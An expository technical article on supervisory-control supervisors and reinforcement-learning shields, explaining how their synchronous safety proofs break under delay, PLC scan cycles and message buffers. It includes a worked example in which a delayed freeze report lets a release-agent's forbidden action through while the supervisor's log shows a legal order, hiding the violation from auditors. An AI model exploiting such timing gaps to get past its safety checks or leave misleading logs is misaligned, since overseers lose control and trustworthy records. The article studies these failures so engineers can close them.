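# Safety guarantees of supervisory-control shields for learned agents under delay and asynchronous execution

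## What supervisors and shields guarantee, and where the proof assumes synchrony

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering for discrete event systems, which change state in jumps, such as when a machine breaks down, a packet arrives or a vehicle enters a section of track. Engineers use the theory to compute a supervisor from a model of such a system and a requirement on its behaviour. The supervisor receives the system's events and blocks some of them so that the system never breaks the requirement. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded the theory in the 1980s, and engineers have applied it to factories, traffic and communication networks. Since about 2017, machine-learning researchers have put a closely related device, the shield, around agents that learn by trial and error. A shield removes or replaces the agent's unsafe actions before they take effect.

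Supervisors and shields are attractive because they come with a proof that covers every choice the agent could make. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agent is a neural network whose inner workings nobody can check. But the proof is about a model, which usually assumes that the supervisor and the system take each step together. In practice they exchange signals, which take time, so a reading can arrive late, a command can take effect late, or the two can cross on the way. Control engineers call this mismatch the inexact synchronisation problem. The damage it does varies greatly from system to system, which can be explained by what the synchronous proof establishes and the step at which it uses synchrony.

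### Events, plant and supervisor

Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a system by the order of its events but not their times. Every event has a label from a finite alphabet Σ. A finite sequence of labels is a string, or history, and a set of strings is a language. The system under control, called the plant, is an automaton, which is a set of states with labelled transitions between them. For example, a machine with the states Idle, Working and Down can start a job, finish it, break down and return from repair. Its language L contains every string it can generate from Idle, such as "start, break down, repair", but not "finish, finish". L also contains every beginning of each of its strings, since the machine must go through the first two events to reach the third. The designer marks some states as the end of a task, which for this machine is Idle.

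The alphabet consists of controllable events, which a supervisor can prevent, such as the start of a job, and uncontrollable events, which it cannot, such as a breakdown or the loss of a packet. A supervisor is a function f that takes the history so far and returns the set of events that may come next, which must include every uncontrollable event. A supervisor cannot force an event to happen. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) compares supervisors to parents, who can take options away but cannot make things happen.

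The closed loop, which is the behaviour of plant and supervisor together, is defined recursively. The empty history belongs to it. A history w followed by an event σ belongs to it exactly when w belongs to it, the plant can execute σ after w, and σ is in f(w). One can also write the supervisor as a second automaton that runs in parallel with the plant. An event can occur only if both automata have a transition for it, and when it occurs, both change state simultaneously. This is the synchronous composition of the two, which *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) describes as a common way to define the controlled system.

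Ramadge and Wonham also say that the plant's transitions occur asynchronously, meaning that no clock drives them and that, for example, two machines in one factory take their steps independently. This does not allow the supervisor to lag behind the plant, because in the definition above f receives the exact history w after which σ occurs.

### Controllability, nonblocking and the best supervisor

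Let K be the set of histories that the requirement allows, and suppose that every beginning of a legal history is itself legal. A supervisor cannot enforce every such K. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K,

where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. In words: take a legal history, add any uncontrollable event that the plant could produce at that point, and the result must still be legal. Their basic theorem is that a supervisor exists whose closed loop generates exactly K if and only if K is controllable (and not empty).

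If some legal history had a possible uncontrollable continuation outside K, no supervisor could stop the plant from taking it, so K must be controllable. Conversely, suppose that K is controllable, and let f(w) contain all uncontrollable events together with the controllable events that keep the history inside K. Then every history of the closed loop lies in K, by an induction on length that can fail under delay. A controllable event σ after w keeps the history in K because σ is in f(w), and an uncontrollable event does so because of the inclusion above.

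A supervisor that disables every event it can is at least as safe as any other, but it may prevent the plant from completing its task. Supervisory control theory therefore also requires the supervisor to be nonblocking, meaning that from every state the closed loop can reach, it must still be possible to reach a marked state, where the task is complete. The two requirements can be incompatible. Ehlers and colleagues give a plant that can only produce the sequence u, c, u, where u is uncontrollable and c is controllable. The safety requirement forbids the last u, and the task is complete after "u, c". A supervisor that permits c cannot prevent the forbidden u, while one that disables c leaves the plant stuck after the first u with its task unfinished, so no supervisor can meet both requirements.

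When K is not controllable, it still has a largest controllable part, though this may be empty. Ramadge and Wonham call it the supremal controllable sublanguage of K. It exists because the union of controllable languages is also controllable. Any history in the union belongs to at least one of those languages, which already contains the history's uncontrollable continuations. A supervisor that attains the supremal controllable sublanguage is maximally permissive, meaning that it forbids nothing beyond what the guarantee requires. For a plant and a requirement given as automata with m and n states, Ramadge and Wonham's iteration finds this sublanguage in at most mn rounds. However, they noted in 1989 that a single best solution is not guaranteed to exist in some extensions of the theory, namely those with communication delay or simultaneous events.

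### Removing the dangerous states

In practice the computation usually works on states and not on strings. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, who apply the theory to language-model agents that call software tools, give a compact version. Let Q be the finite set of reachable states and B the set of forbidden ones. The procedure starts with all states outside B:

W₀ = Q \ B.

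In each round it removes every state from which some uncontrollable event leads out of the current set:

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ \ UPre(Q \ Wⱼ),

where UPre(Y) is the set of states with an uncontrollable transition into Y. A state one uncontrollable event away from danger goes in the first round, a state two such events away in the second, and so on. Since the set only shrinks and Q is finite, the rounds come to a stop at a fixed point, the largest set of allowed states that no uncontrollable event can leave. The supervisor permits a controllable event exactly when it leads to a state inside this set.

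Nonblocking requires a second kind of removal, which deletes every state that cannot reach a finishing state without leaving the set. A remaining state may then have an uncontrollable transition into a deleted one, so Gu and Zhu alternate the two removals until neither changes anything. If the initial state remains, the result gives the maximally permissive supervisor that is safe and nonblocking; otherwise, no such supervisor exists.

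Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The resulting supervisor has only two states. At the start, one exit is open for each animal. Once either animal leaves its room, the supervisor closes the other's exit. This is correct in the model, where the animals move one at a time and the supervisor always responds before the next move. If a door closed a second late, both animals could be out at once, which the supervisor is meant to prevent.

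### Shields as strategies in a game

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, receives a new state and a numerical reward from the environment, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward. The agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it has not yet learned. Penalties can discourage unsafe actions but do not rule them out. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents shielding as the approach that prevents unsafe actions, both during and after training.

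*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment by solving a two-player safety game. In each state, the environment chooses an input, then the system chooses an output, and both choices determine the next state. The system wins if the play never leaves the safe states. The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, and the shield is such a strategy in executable form. A car heading for a cliff must start braking well before the edge, so the winning region excludes the states from which braking would come too late, as well as those beyond the edge.

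The algorithm works backwards, much as Gu and Zhu's does. It starts with the unsafe states and adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a state already on the list. This takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. In the survey's running example, a delivery drone flies on a grid in a south-west wind. One cell next to a building is dangerous because the wind can carry the drone into the building whether it flies north or east.

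A shield can be placed before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces only unsafe actions with safe ones. In one of the survey's demonstrations, the drone shares the grid with a second drone, modeled as an adversary trying to collide with it. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never violated the safety requirement and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took, though both reached a similar reward.

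The survey also describes shields for cases where absolute safety is unattainable. These permit an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps can still be kept below a threshold. This check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent instead takes a small permitted risk at every step, its probability of reaching an unsafe state over the whole run can exceed the threshold, even though the shield is working as designed. The proofs discussed here concern absolute safety.

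### How the two guarantees compare

The survey treats shielding as an instance of supervisory control, with the shield as a high-level controller that disables some of the learner's actions. Three differences between supervisors and shields matter when there is delay.

A supervisor only disables events, whereas a shield may substitute an action. For example, when a vehicle approaches a cliff, a shield can brake, but a supervisor can only forbid the accelerator, so something else in the plant must brake.

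The timing of moves also differs, as Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019) show in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*. A reactive module, the class of devices to which shields belong, reads one input and writes one output in every computation cycle. A supervisor issues a new set of allowed events after each single event of the plant, and the plant may produce any number of uncontrollable events before it executes a controllable one. The game thus has a fixed rhythm that the event model lacks. (Factory controllers, which read their inputs once per cycle, have a rhythm of their own, and it does not fit the event model well.)

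Finally, the two settings differ in whether the system can wait. A supervisor that enforces only safety may disable every controllable event, so a state is dangerous only if uncontrollable events can lead from it to a forbidden one. In the game, the agent has to move in every round, so a state is also dangerous if all its actions are bad. If a system can safely do nothing, unlike a car at speed, a designer can often make it more tolerant of delay by having it wait, although it will then run more slowly.

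Both guarantees depend on the model. According to the survey, if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a conservative abstraction, one that covers everything the real environment can do. This requirement applies to the connection between plant and supervisor as well as to the plant itself, such as the physics of the car or the strength of the wind. Even a model that describes the plant perfectly can be wrong about that connection.

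### The release and the freeze

Gu and Zhu use an agent that releases software as their main case, and a four-state model of it is enough to show the problem. The event "release" is controllable and puts a new version into service. The event "freeze" is uncontrollable and halts releases, for instance after an incident. A release must not follow a freeze, although a freeze may follow a release. The model allows one release.

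| State | Situation | A freeze leads to | A release leads to | Supervisor on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | nothing has happened yet | Frozen | Released | permits |
| Frozen | a freeze holds, no release so far | (not possible) | Violated | refuses |
| Released | the release is out | Released | (not possible) | – |
| Violated | a release came after a freeze | – | – | – |

The legal histories are the empty history, a single freeze, and a release followed by any number of freezes. This set is controllable because a freeze is legal after the empty history or after a release, and no further freeze can occur in Frozen. The fixed-point computation begins with Open, Frozen and Released, and stops at once because no freeze leads from these states to Violated. The supervisor that permits a release in Open and refuses it in Frozen is therefore correct and maximally permissive.

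It is also nonblocking if the designer marks both Released and Frozen as finishing states, so that abandoning the release counts as an end. If only Released were marked, the second kind of removal would delete Frozen, because Released can't be reached from it. The first kind would then delete Open, because a freeze there leads to Frozen, and no supervisor would be left.

Now suppose that the report of a freeze takes one second to reach the supervisor. When a freeze occurs, the plant moves to Frozen while the supervisor is still in Open. Half a second later, the agent proposes a release. The supervisor permits it and moves to Released, and the plant executes it and moves to Violated. When the report of the freeze arrives, the supervisor is in a state where a freeze is harmless. Its log therefore shows the legal sequence "release, freeze" instead of the actual sequence "freeze, release", so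 an auditor who had only that log would not detect the violation.

The induction fails at the step for controllable events. In that step, σ occurs after w, so σ is in f(w), and therefore w followed by σ is legal. In the delayed loop, the release occurs after the history "freeze", but the permission comes from f applied to the empty history. That permission implies only that "release" on its own is legal, not that "freeze, release" is. The controllability condition still holds because it covers only uncontrollable events, so rechecking it would not reveal the fault.

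A late command does the same damage as a late report. Suppose the supervisor receives every freeze instantly, but its permission takes a second to reach the plant. If a freeze occurs during that second, the permission is already on its way, and the plant again executes the forbidden order. Gu and Zhu's proof that safety carries over from the model to the running system excludes both possibilities by assumption. They list an unreported freeze among the cases that break the proof, and they require every such event to reach the supervising software before it admits the next action, for instance through a query to the source of the freeze before each release. Since the answer to a query can go out of date, they also require an admitted action to take effect together with its entry in the supervisor's record, with no outside event in between. This makes the check and the action atomic, which restores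 the synchronous step by construction.

Recasting the example as a game does not help, because neither order of play includes the run in which a freeze falls between the shield's last reading and the moment the action takes effect. If the environment moves first in each round, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the shield receives any freeze of the current round before it responds. If the agent moves first, as in the survey's version, a freeze in the same round comes after the release and is legal. Letting the shield substitute actions does not help either, because a last reading of Open gives no reason to substitute one.

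### What a remote supervisor can still do

Since the supervisor may not have seen a freeze when it decides, one possible repair is to treat freezes as unobservable and use Ramadge and Wonham's theory of control under partial observation. In this theory, a map P sends each history to what the supervisor observes of it, and the supervisor must act the same way after any two histories with the same observation. K is observable if, whenever two legal histories have the same observation, every next event that the plant could produce after both is either legal after both or illegal after both. A supervisor that attains K under partial observation exists exactly when K is controllable and observable.

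Suppose P erases the freeze. The empty history and the history "freeze" then look the same. A release is legal after the former and illegal after the latter, so K is controllable but not observable. Any supervisor that permits a release when it has no report of a freeze also permits one after an unseen freeze. A safe supervisor must therefore refuse the release in both cases, which leaves only the empty history and "freeze". Reports that do arrive don't help, because a release is illegal after a reported freeze anyway, so the only safe remote supervisor never permits a release. This supervisor still counts as nonblocking because the plant can always finish by freezing, so the nonblocking property does not rule out a useless system.

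A faster connection would not help either. If the delay were one millisecond instead of one second, the supervisor could rule out any freeze older than a millisecond, but a freeze may have occurred since. Even a short delay matters here because a single freeze turns a legal release into a violation, and a freeze can come at any time. In some other plants, a supervisor can guarantee safety despite missing information. Ramadge and Wonham describe a one-way track of four sections between two stations, on which two vehicles must never share a section and one of the crossings between sections produces no signal. A safe supervisor holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section. This adds some waiting and reduces the automaton for the permitted behaviour from 30 states and 40 transitions to 26 states and 32 transitions. The supervisor can use the distance between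 the vehicles to make up for the missing signal. It has no similar margin in the release example, because there is no intermediate state between "not yet released" and "released".

Changing the plant solves this problem. Suppose that the release server keeps its own record of freezes and, in one indivisible operation, checks this record and either carries out the release or rejects it. The plant then has no transition from Frozen to Violated, so the forbidden history cannot occur. The remote supervisor may permit a release whenever it has no report of a freeze, and a stale permission leads only to one rejected request. The safety proof holds again, but it now depends on the server's check. The remote supervisor contributes to the proof only for requirements that the server does not check itself.

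## Factory controllers that read their inputs once per cycle

In a factory, a supervisor usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer connected directly to sensors and to actuators such as motors and valves. The supervisor may be only metres from the plant, but it does not respond to events as they happen, because a PLC works in repeated scan cycles. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) divides each cycle into three phases: the controller reads the sensors, runs its program, and sends commands to the actuators. If a cycle exceeds a set time limit, the controller stops with an error. *PLC Implementation of Symbolic, Modular Supervisory Controllers* (Prenzel and Provost, 2018) gives typical cycle times of 1 to 100 milliseconds.

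In the second phase, the program computes its commands from the sensor values read in the first. Every line of the program uses the same values, which keeps the computation consistent. But if a sensor changes after the reading, the program still issues commands based on the old value and reads the new one only in the next cycle. The supervisor therefore receives the history only up to the last reading, which violates the assumption of the synchronous proof.

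Modellers usually defend the synchronous model by arguing, as *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* (2012) does, that if the supervisor reacts fast enough to the machine's signals, the two can be modelled as processes that synchronise with each other. But Fabian and Hellgren, in *PLC-based Implementation of Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems* (1998), thought the discrepancy between the abstract supervisor and its physical implementation, especially on PLCs, was the main reason the theory had very few industrial applications after more than a decade of academic work. Twenty years later, Prenzel and Provost still called industrial applications scarce.

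### Five problems between the model and the program

Supervisory control theory is written in terms of events, but a PLC reads signals that are either on or off. A program therefore compares each input with its value in the previous cycle and treats a change as an event, called a rising edge if the signal went on and a falling edge if it went off. The problems Fabian and Hellgren describe come from this conversion and from the cycle itself. *PLC-Based Implementation of Local Modular Supervisory Control for Manufacturing Systems* (Leal, da Cruz and Hounsell, 2012) lists five of them.

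Causality is the question of whether the plant or the controller generates an event. In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, the plant generates all events, even the controllable ones. But a real conveyor belt does not start by itself, so a program has to issue the controllable events as commands. An existing control program can issue them while a separate supervisor enforces safety around it, much like a shield. *Applicability of supervisory control theory for the supervision of PLC programs* describes SynTACS, a tool that works this way. More often, the supervisor's own program issues the commands. This also raises the choice problem, because a maximally permissive supervisor may permit several commands in the same state without specifying which one to take.

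The avalanche effect occurs when one event moves the program through several states in a single cycle. Suppose each press of a button should move a fan up one step, from Off to Slow or from Slow to Fast. The program has one line for each step and runs them in order. After a single press, the first line changes the state from Off to Slow. The second line then applies as well, because the state is now Slow and the press is still recorded, so the fan ends up in Fast.

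When two inputs change between two consecutive readings, the program registers both changes at once, whatever their real order. This is called simultaneity. Leal and colleagues illustrate it with an automaton in which the order of two uncontrollable events, B and C, determines whether the next command is E or F. For example, B and C could be the interruptions of two light barriers on a conveyor, with B occurring first when a workpiece moves right and C first when it moves left. E would then start the machine on the right, and F the machine on the left.

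| State | B leads to | C leads to | Command permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B seen | C seen | none |
| B seen | – | Moving right | none |
| C seen | Moving left | – | none |
| Moving right | – | – | E |
| Moving left | – | – | F |

If both edges appear in one reading, the program has to process them in some order. If it always processes B before C, it starts the machine on the right even when the workpiece is moving left.

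Interleave insensitivity, a property named by Fabian and Hellgren, rules this out. It concerns any two strings of uncontrollable events that can each follow a legal history *s*. If *w* and *w′* are mergers of the two strings that keep the order within each, and the plant can produce both after *s*, the supervisor must make the same decision after *sw* as after *sw′*. The conveyor automaton fails with the shortest possible strings, "B" and "C". A designer could repair it by adding a sensor that reports the direction, or by permitting neither command until a later signal confirms where the workpiece went, though waiting for that signal would add some time for every workpiece.

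Simultaneous events can also lead to contradictory commands. In *Interpreted Higher-Dimensional Automata for Concurrent Discrete-Event Control*, Bellier, Faraut and colleagues (2026) show that the usual models hide this fault because they place concurrent events in a sequence, so two conflicting outputs never fall in the same step. Their method constructs an explicit element for every set of transitions that can fire together and combines the set's output requirements. If the combination is contradictory, such as an order for a chariot to move left and right at once, the designer gets a sequence of steps leading to the fault. The method finds output conflicts before the controller runs, but it does not cover an input that changes after the controller has read it.

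That last case is inexact synchronisation, the fifth problem. It is the late freeze from the release example again, with a delay of milliseconds.

### Which problems endanger safety

Causality and choice alone can't make a system unsafe. If the program picks one command from those that the supervisor permits at that moment, every history it produces is also a history of the synchronous closed loop. The safety proof covers all of those histories, so it still holds when the program produces only some of them. The nonblocking proof may no longer hold, because the program's choices may remove the only continuation that completes the task.

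Eclipse's *Non-blocking under control check*, part of the documentation for the synthesis toolset CIF, gives an example. A supervisor permits action 1 and then action 2, after which a button press returns the system to the start. The task is complete only if someone presses the button between the two actions. The supervisor is nonblocking because a press is possible at that point. However, CIF's generated code executes all available controllable events before it processes inputs again, so action 2 always immediately follows action 1. The system therefore repeats this sequence forever without completing its task, even though the supervisor permits every step.

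Choice becomes a safety problem if the program issues several commands based on one evaluation. Leal and colleagues' case study is a transfer line of six machines and four buffers, each with room for one part. Machines 2 and 4 deliver into the same buffer. When the buffer is empty and both machines are idle, the supervisor permits either to start, but starting one disables the other. A program that starts both in one cycle will end up with two parts for a buffer that holds one, because the supervisor cannot prevent a machine from finishing once it has started.

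The avalanche effect, simultaneity and inexact synchronisation all threaten safety directly, because each can leave the program in a different state from the plant, and the program then applies the rule for the wrong state. They can also cause blocking, for example if the program waits for an event that has already happened. The avalanche effect is a programming fault that careful coding removes for every model, but whether the other two do harm depends on the plant and the requirement.

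### Two loops and an error mode

Prenzel and Provost implemented supervisory control with a code generator for a course at the Technical University of Munich. Students in the course control a model factory that has cranes, conveyor belts and a welding robot, with 130 on/off inputs and 150 on/off outputs in total. The students model the plant and the requirements, a synthesis tool called Supremica computes the supervisor, and the generator translates it into PLC code.

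After each reading, the program first loops over the uncontrollable events. For each edge it has detected, it checks whether the plant models allow the corresponding event in their current states. If they do, it works out which transitions the event triggers and only then updates the states, so that one event cannot trigger several transitions in a row (the avalanche effect). If they do not, the program enters an error mode and stays there until someone restarts it. Prenzel and Provost considered ignoring the unexpected event instead, but decided against it because the event shows that the plant model is wrong, and the safety guarantee depends on that model.

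A second loop then goes through the controllable events in a fixed order. It issues each command that the plant models, the requirements and the supervisor all permit, and updates the states before checking the next. In a case like that of machines 2 and 4, starting the first machine would therefore block the second from starting in the same cycle. The program writes the outputs at the end.

The error mode can raise false alarms and miss real violations. If the model requires event E1 before event E2 and both arrive in one reading, the program may process E2 first and stop a plant that is behaving correctly. To avoid such false alarms, it would have to try every order of the events, which is N! orders for N events, or 120 for five. The error mode can miss a violation because it reacts only to sequences that the model excludes. When an event overtakes a command in transit, the sequence that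 the program records may be legal, as it was in the supervisor's log of the release and the freeze. Even a justified stop protects the plant only if the plant is safe without further commands.

An earlier version stored the supervisor as a single automaton, and its program files crashed the PLC software beyond a couple of thousand states. The new version keeps the component models separate and adds Boolean conditions that block the same events as the single automaton would. A medium-sized module with 10 inputs and 20 outputs needed 20 plant models and 20 requirement models, which together form a supervisor with 10¹² states (forty two-state models would have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², combinations). The code has 2,000 lines and typically runs in under 500 microseconds.

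The cycle is much longer, and Prenzel and Provost found that 10 to 40 milliseconds worked best for their plant. If the cycle is too long, for example above 60 milliseconds, a signal can turn on and off between two readings, and the program misses both changes. If it is too short, the program picks up the flicker that some sensors produce when they switch, and counts one change as several.

### Several commands per cycle

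Prenzel and Provost first considered issuing only one command per cycle, so that the program would read the inputs again before each further command. This is closer to the theory. But if ten commands are waiting and the cycle takes 10 milliseconds, the last goes out about 100 milliseconds after the first reading. The fixed order of evaluation would also matter more, since commands early in the list would keep going first. They therefore let the program issue every permitted command in every cycle, so that it reacts within one cycle of detecting an input.

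When a program issues several commands in one cycle, an uncontrollable event can no longer intervene between them. Prenzel and Provost leave it to the modeller to account for this. Issuing several commands per cycle also makes inexact synchronisation harder to rule out. The relevant property is delay insensitivity, introduced by Silvano Balemi in 1992, which roughly means that a supervisor's commands stay acceptable while a plant event is still on its way to the supervisor. His check assumes one command per cycle, so a late event can be out of order with only one command. If the program issues three commands from one reading, a late event may actually have occurred before all three or between any two of them. Two late events and three commands, each group in a fixed order, can interleave in ten ways, and the supervisor would have to tolerate every one that the plant can produce.

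Prenzel and Provost had no tool for this larger check, so they did not verify delay insensitivity or interleave insensitivity. They offer instead the rule of thumb that if events can happen close together, their order should not invalidate the control action. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the decisive step of the safety argument to the judgement of the modeller, in this case a student. They report that the implementation proved reliable during the course, but not how often it entered the error mode or how often an event overtook a command. Their results are therefore evidence that the approach is workable, but provide little information about rare violations.

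Later tools have automated part of the job. Eclipse's *Controller properties checker* describes checks that CIF can run on a synthesised supervisor before generating code, for properties that synthesis does not guarantee. For example, they test whether the event loops terminate and whether the order of controllable events affects the resulting state. The second property, called confluence, would guard against simultaneity if the tool also checked it for uncontrollable events, but Eclipse's *CIF controller properties checker improvements/extensions overview* lists that check as an open item. None of the available checks covers an input that changes during the cycle.

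### Interrupts and random choices

DECON9, a nine-step method by Leal and colleagues, also processes uncontrollable events before controllable ones and can handle several of each per cycle. It uses a separate supervisor for each requirement and disables a command if any supervisor disables it. To prevent avalanches, the program deletes an event once it has triggered a transition, then restores it from a second copy before updating the next supervisor, so that every supervisor processes the same events. Hellgren, Lennartson and Fabian (2002), in *Modelling and PLC-based Implementation of Modular Supervisory Control*, had pointed out that a supervisor made of several modules needs this kind of internal synchronisation and that a PLC has no well-defined way to provide it.

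DECON9 differs most from Prenzel and Provost's program in how it makes choices. Once per cycle, before issuing any commands, it works out which ones are disabled, so it needs an explicit step to stop machines 2 and 4 from starting together. This step uses a memory bit that flips every cycle, with one value blocking machine 2 and the other blocking machine 4. Leal and colleagues treat the result as random, since nobody can predict how many cycles will pass before a choice comes up, and they conclude that the controlled system is nonblocking. Prenzel and Provost's fixed order is easier to reproduce but can repeat the same unproductive loop forever. The alternating bit makes such a loop less likely but still possible, because the bit will have the same value at every choice if the choice always recurs after an even number of cycles.

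DECON9 relies on hardware interrupts to address simultaneity and inexact synchronisation. The designer connects the critical sensors to special inputs that suspend the program and register an event when it occurs. This preserves the order of events much more precisely than reading the inputs every 10 milliseconds. It helps less with inexact synchronisation, because the program must still re-evaluate the command it was preparing, and an interrupt that arrives after the outputs have been sent comes too late to change them. Many PLCs also lack such inputs, and Leal and colleagues offer no particular solution for those.

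They do say that the model must be interleave insensitive and delay insensitive to avoid the problems entirely, but none of the nine steps checks for either property. This omission is hard to reconcile with their claim that a program derived from the theory needs no testing. Their better defence is that conventional PLC programs have the same two problems, which engineers find only through long trial and error, if at all, whereas an explicit model lets a designer look for them in advance.

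### Safety PLCs

Where machines work close to people, safety standards require controllers called safety PLCs. Reijnen, Erens and colleagues (2022), in *Supervisory controller synthesis and implementation for safety PLCs*, extend a method that automatically splits a synthesised supervisor into a regular part and a safety part for such a controller. They applied it to a rotating bridge through every stage of development, and the resulting supervisor controlled the real bridge, which shows that synthesis can produce controllers for equipment that could hurt someone. The split supervisor still runs in scan cycles. Because the proof covers the undivided supervisor, any information that one part needs from the other has to arrive before that part computes its outputs.

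Safety rules can make the cycle more rigid. A comment in the source code of Eclipse's PLC code generator cites a requirement that a program write each safety output only once per cycle. Under this requirement, a designer cannot have the program respond to input changes within a cycle by repeatedly rereading the inputs and rewriting a safety output.

### Whether a faster cycle is enough

A controller that reads its inputs once per cycle may miss an input or react to it too late, but engineers often reply that this can be harmless if execution is fast compared with the events around it. *Unambiguous Interpretation of IEC 60848 GRAFCET based on a Literature Review* (2023), which examines a graphical language for specifying controllers, reports this view. Eclipse's *CIF PLC code generator (stable)* likewise calls for a cycle short enough to catch all input changes, with a default of 10 milliseconds.

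The reply is correct about missed edges, because the program detects every change if every signal keeps each value for longer than the time between two readings. It is correct about simultaneity only if the plant guarantees a minimum time between the events whose order matters. In the conveyor example, the distance between the light barriers and the top speed of the belt determine this minimum. Two independent machines have no such minimum, because they can finish their jobs arbitrarily close together.

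Inexact synchronisation depends more on the time between reading inputs and writing outputs than on the length of the cycle. If Prenzel and Provost's program wrote its outputs as soon as it finished, this gap would be about half a millisecond, plus the time signals spend in the wiring and devices. Suppose a machine receives a certain command once a minute, and a signal that makes the command unsafe arrives once an hour, at unrelated times. With a half-millisecond gap, the signal would arrive in the gap just before such a command about once in 14 years. A hundred such machines would have about seven cases a year. Halving the gap would halve this number, but any remaining gap would still allow some cases.

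The assumption that commands and plant events occur at unrelated times is also optimistic, because most commands on a production line are responses to plant events and so occur close to them. If a workpiece triggers a command and then, within a millisecond, triggers a second sensor whose signal should have prevented that command, the command and the signal can cross on every workpiece.

The designer also cannot shorten the gap indefinitely. Prenzel and Provost suggest filters for sensors that flicker, but a filter has to wait until the signal settles, which adds delay. They also let some actions, such as driving a motor for one second, run without interruption once the supervisor has permitted them. A faster PLC does not help with events during that second, so the model has to allow for them from the start. If a supervisor fails the two insensitivity conditions, a shorter cycle makes violations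 rarer but also harder to find by testing.

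## Supervisor and plant joined by message buffers

Checking a factory controller for delay insensitivity, which neither Leal and colleagues nor Prenzel and Provost did, requires a model in which messages take time. The synchronous theory lacks one. As *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems in an asynchronous setting* (2019) explains, that theory treats the supervisor enabling an event, the plant executing it, and the supervisor observing it as one event. With delay, the three happen at different times. *A Process Algebra for Supervisory Coordination* (Baeten, van Beek and colleagues, 2011) notes that asynchronous communication affects almost every implementation of a supervisor.

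A designer has the least work to do if a supervisor computed for synchronous communication still works unchanged when message buffers connect it to the plant. In the early 1990s, Silvano Balemi looked for conditions under which it does. *A theory of desynchronisable closed loop systems* (Beohar and Cuijpers, 2010) later gave conditions that cover buffers of any size.

### Commands as inputs, plant events as outputs

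Balemi (1993), in *Input/Output Discrete Event Processes and System Modeling*, proposed that the plant reads some events, called commands, as inputs and produces others, called responses, as outputs. A controllable event is then a message from the supervisor to the plant, and an uncontrollable event is a message from the plant to the supervisor. Without delay this is only a change of interpretation, since Balemi and Brunner (1992), in *Supervision of Discrete Event Systems with Communication Delays*, show that the synthesis problem can be recast in the older framework, where the plant generates every event. The change matters with delay because an event's sender and receiver may handle it at different times.

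In *Supervisory Control of a Rapid Thermal Multiprocessor*, Balemi and colleagues (1993) applied this interpretation to a piece of semiconductor manufacturing equipment whose processing recipes change often. For a recipe that grows an oxide layer, they computed a supervisor over about a million states using binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent large sets of states. They also described the control software that implements the supervisor. This work shows that the approach could handle a realistic machine, but it is not evidence that the supervisor tolerates every delay.

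Balemi introduced an operator that models the delay of messages between plant and supervisor. According to Beohar and Cuijpers, he let the plant's outputs occur asynchronously but required the supervisor's outputs to occur synchronously, so only the plant's messages could arrive late. Xu and Kumar later removed this restriction for bounded delays.

### Delay-insensitive languages

Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian (2021), in *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems*, summarise Balemi's condition in one line: an uncontrollable event must not invalidate a command that is already enabled. For a language K, this means that for every history s, command c and uncontrollable event u,

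if sc ∈ K and su ∈ K, then suc ∈ K.

They report that under this condition, the conventional supervisor is robust to delay and remains nonblocking and maximally permissive. However, the condition excludes many applications.

A safety argument needs to check the condition with K as the set of legal histories. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe the condition as a property of the plant's language, but the release server passes that test because it accepts a release after a freeze, which is the fault. If K is the set of legal histories, the release server fails, because "release" and "freeze" are each legal but "freeze, release" is not. Zhu, Lin and colleagues come closer to this check in *Supervisor Synthesis for Networked Discrete Event Systems with Delays*, where they say that Balemi's solution depends on the existence of a controllable, delay-insensitive language.

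Even then, the one-line condition covers only the command that crosses with the event. Suppose the legal histories are "c, u, d" and "u, c", together with their prefixes, where d is a command that the plant would accept at any time. The condition holds because "u, c" is legal. Now suppose u occurs first but its report arrives late. The supervisor sends c, receives the report of u, and sends d because it has recorded the history as "c, u". The plant has then executed "u, c, d", which is illegal. A sufficient condition must therefore also compare what may follow each order.

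### Buffers that do not preserve order

Beohar and Cuijpers place two buffers between plant and supervisor, one for commands and one for plant events. Each buffer is a bag, which can deliver its stored messages in any order. They justify this choice by showing that independent queues, one for each kind of message, together behave like a bag. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since many communication networks let messages overtake each other. The choice is also conservative, because every run with a queue that preserves order is a possible run with a large enough bag.

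Each message now takes two steps, because the sender puts it into a bag and the receiver later takes it out. In the synchronous loop a message takes only one step, so comparing the two systems requires hiding either the sending or the receiving step. Beohar and Cuijpers list four ways to do this.

| Hidden steps | A command counts when | A plant event counts when |
|---|---|---|
| between plant and bags | the supervisor sends it | the supervisor receives it |
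| between supervisor and bags | the plant receives it | the plant produces it |
| all receipts | the supervisor sends it | the plant produces it |
| all sends | the plant receives it | the supervisor receives it |

The first row gives the supervisor's record of events, and the second gives the plant's. Beohar and Cuijpers use the supervisor's record because it makes the proof easier. A synthesised supervisor has the same states and transitions as the synchronous closed loop, apart from the labels, and hiding the exchanges on the plant's side leaves the supervisor unchanged.

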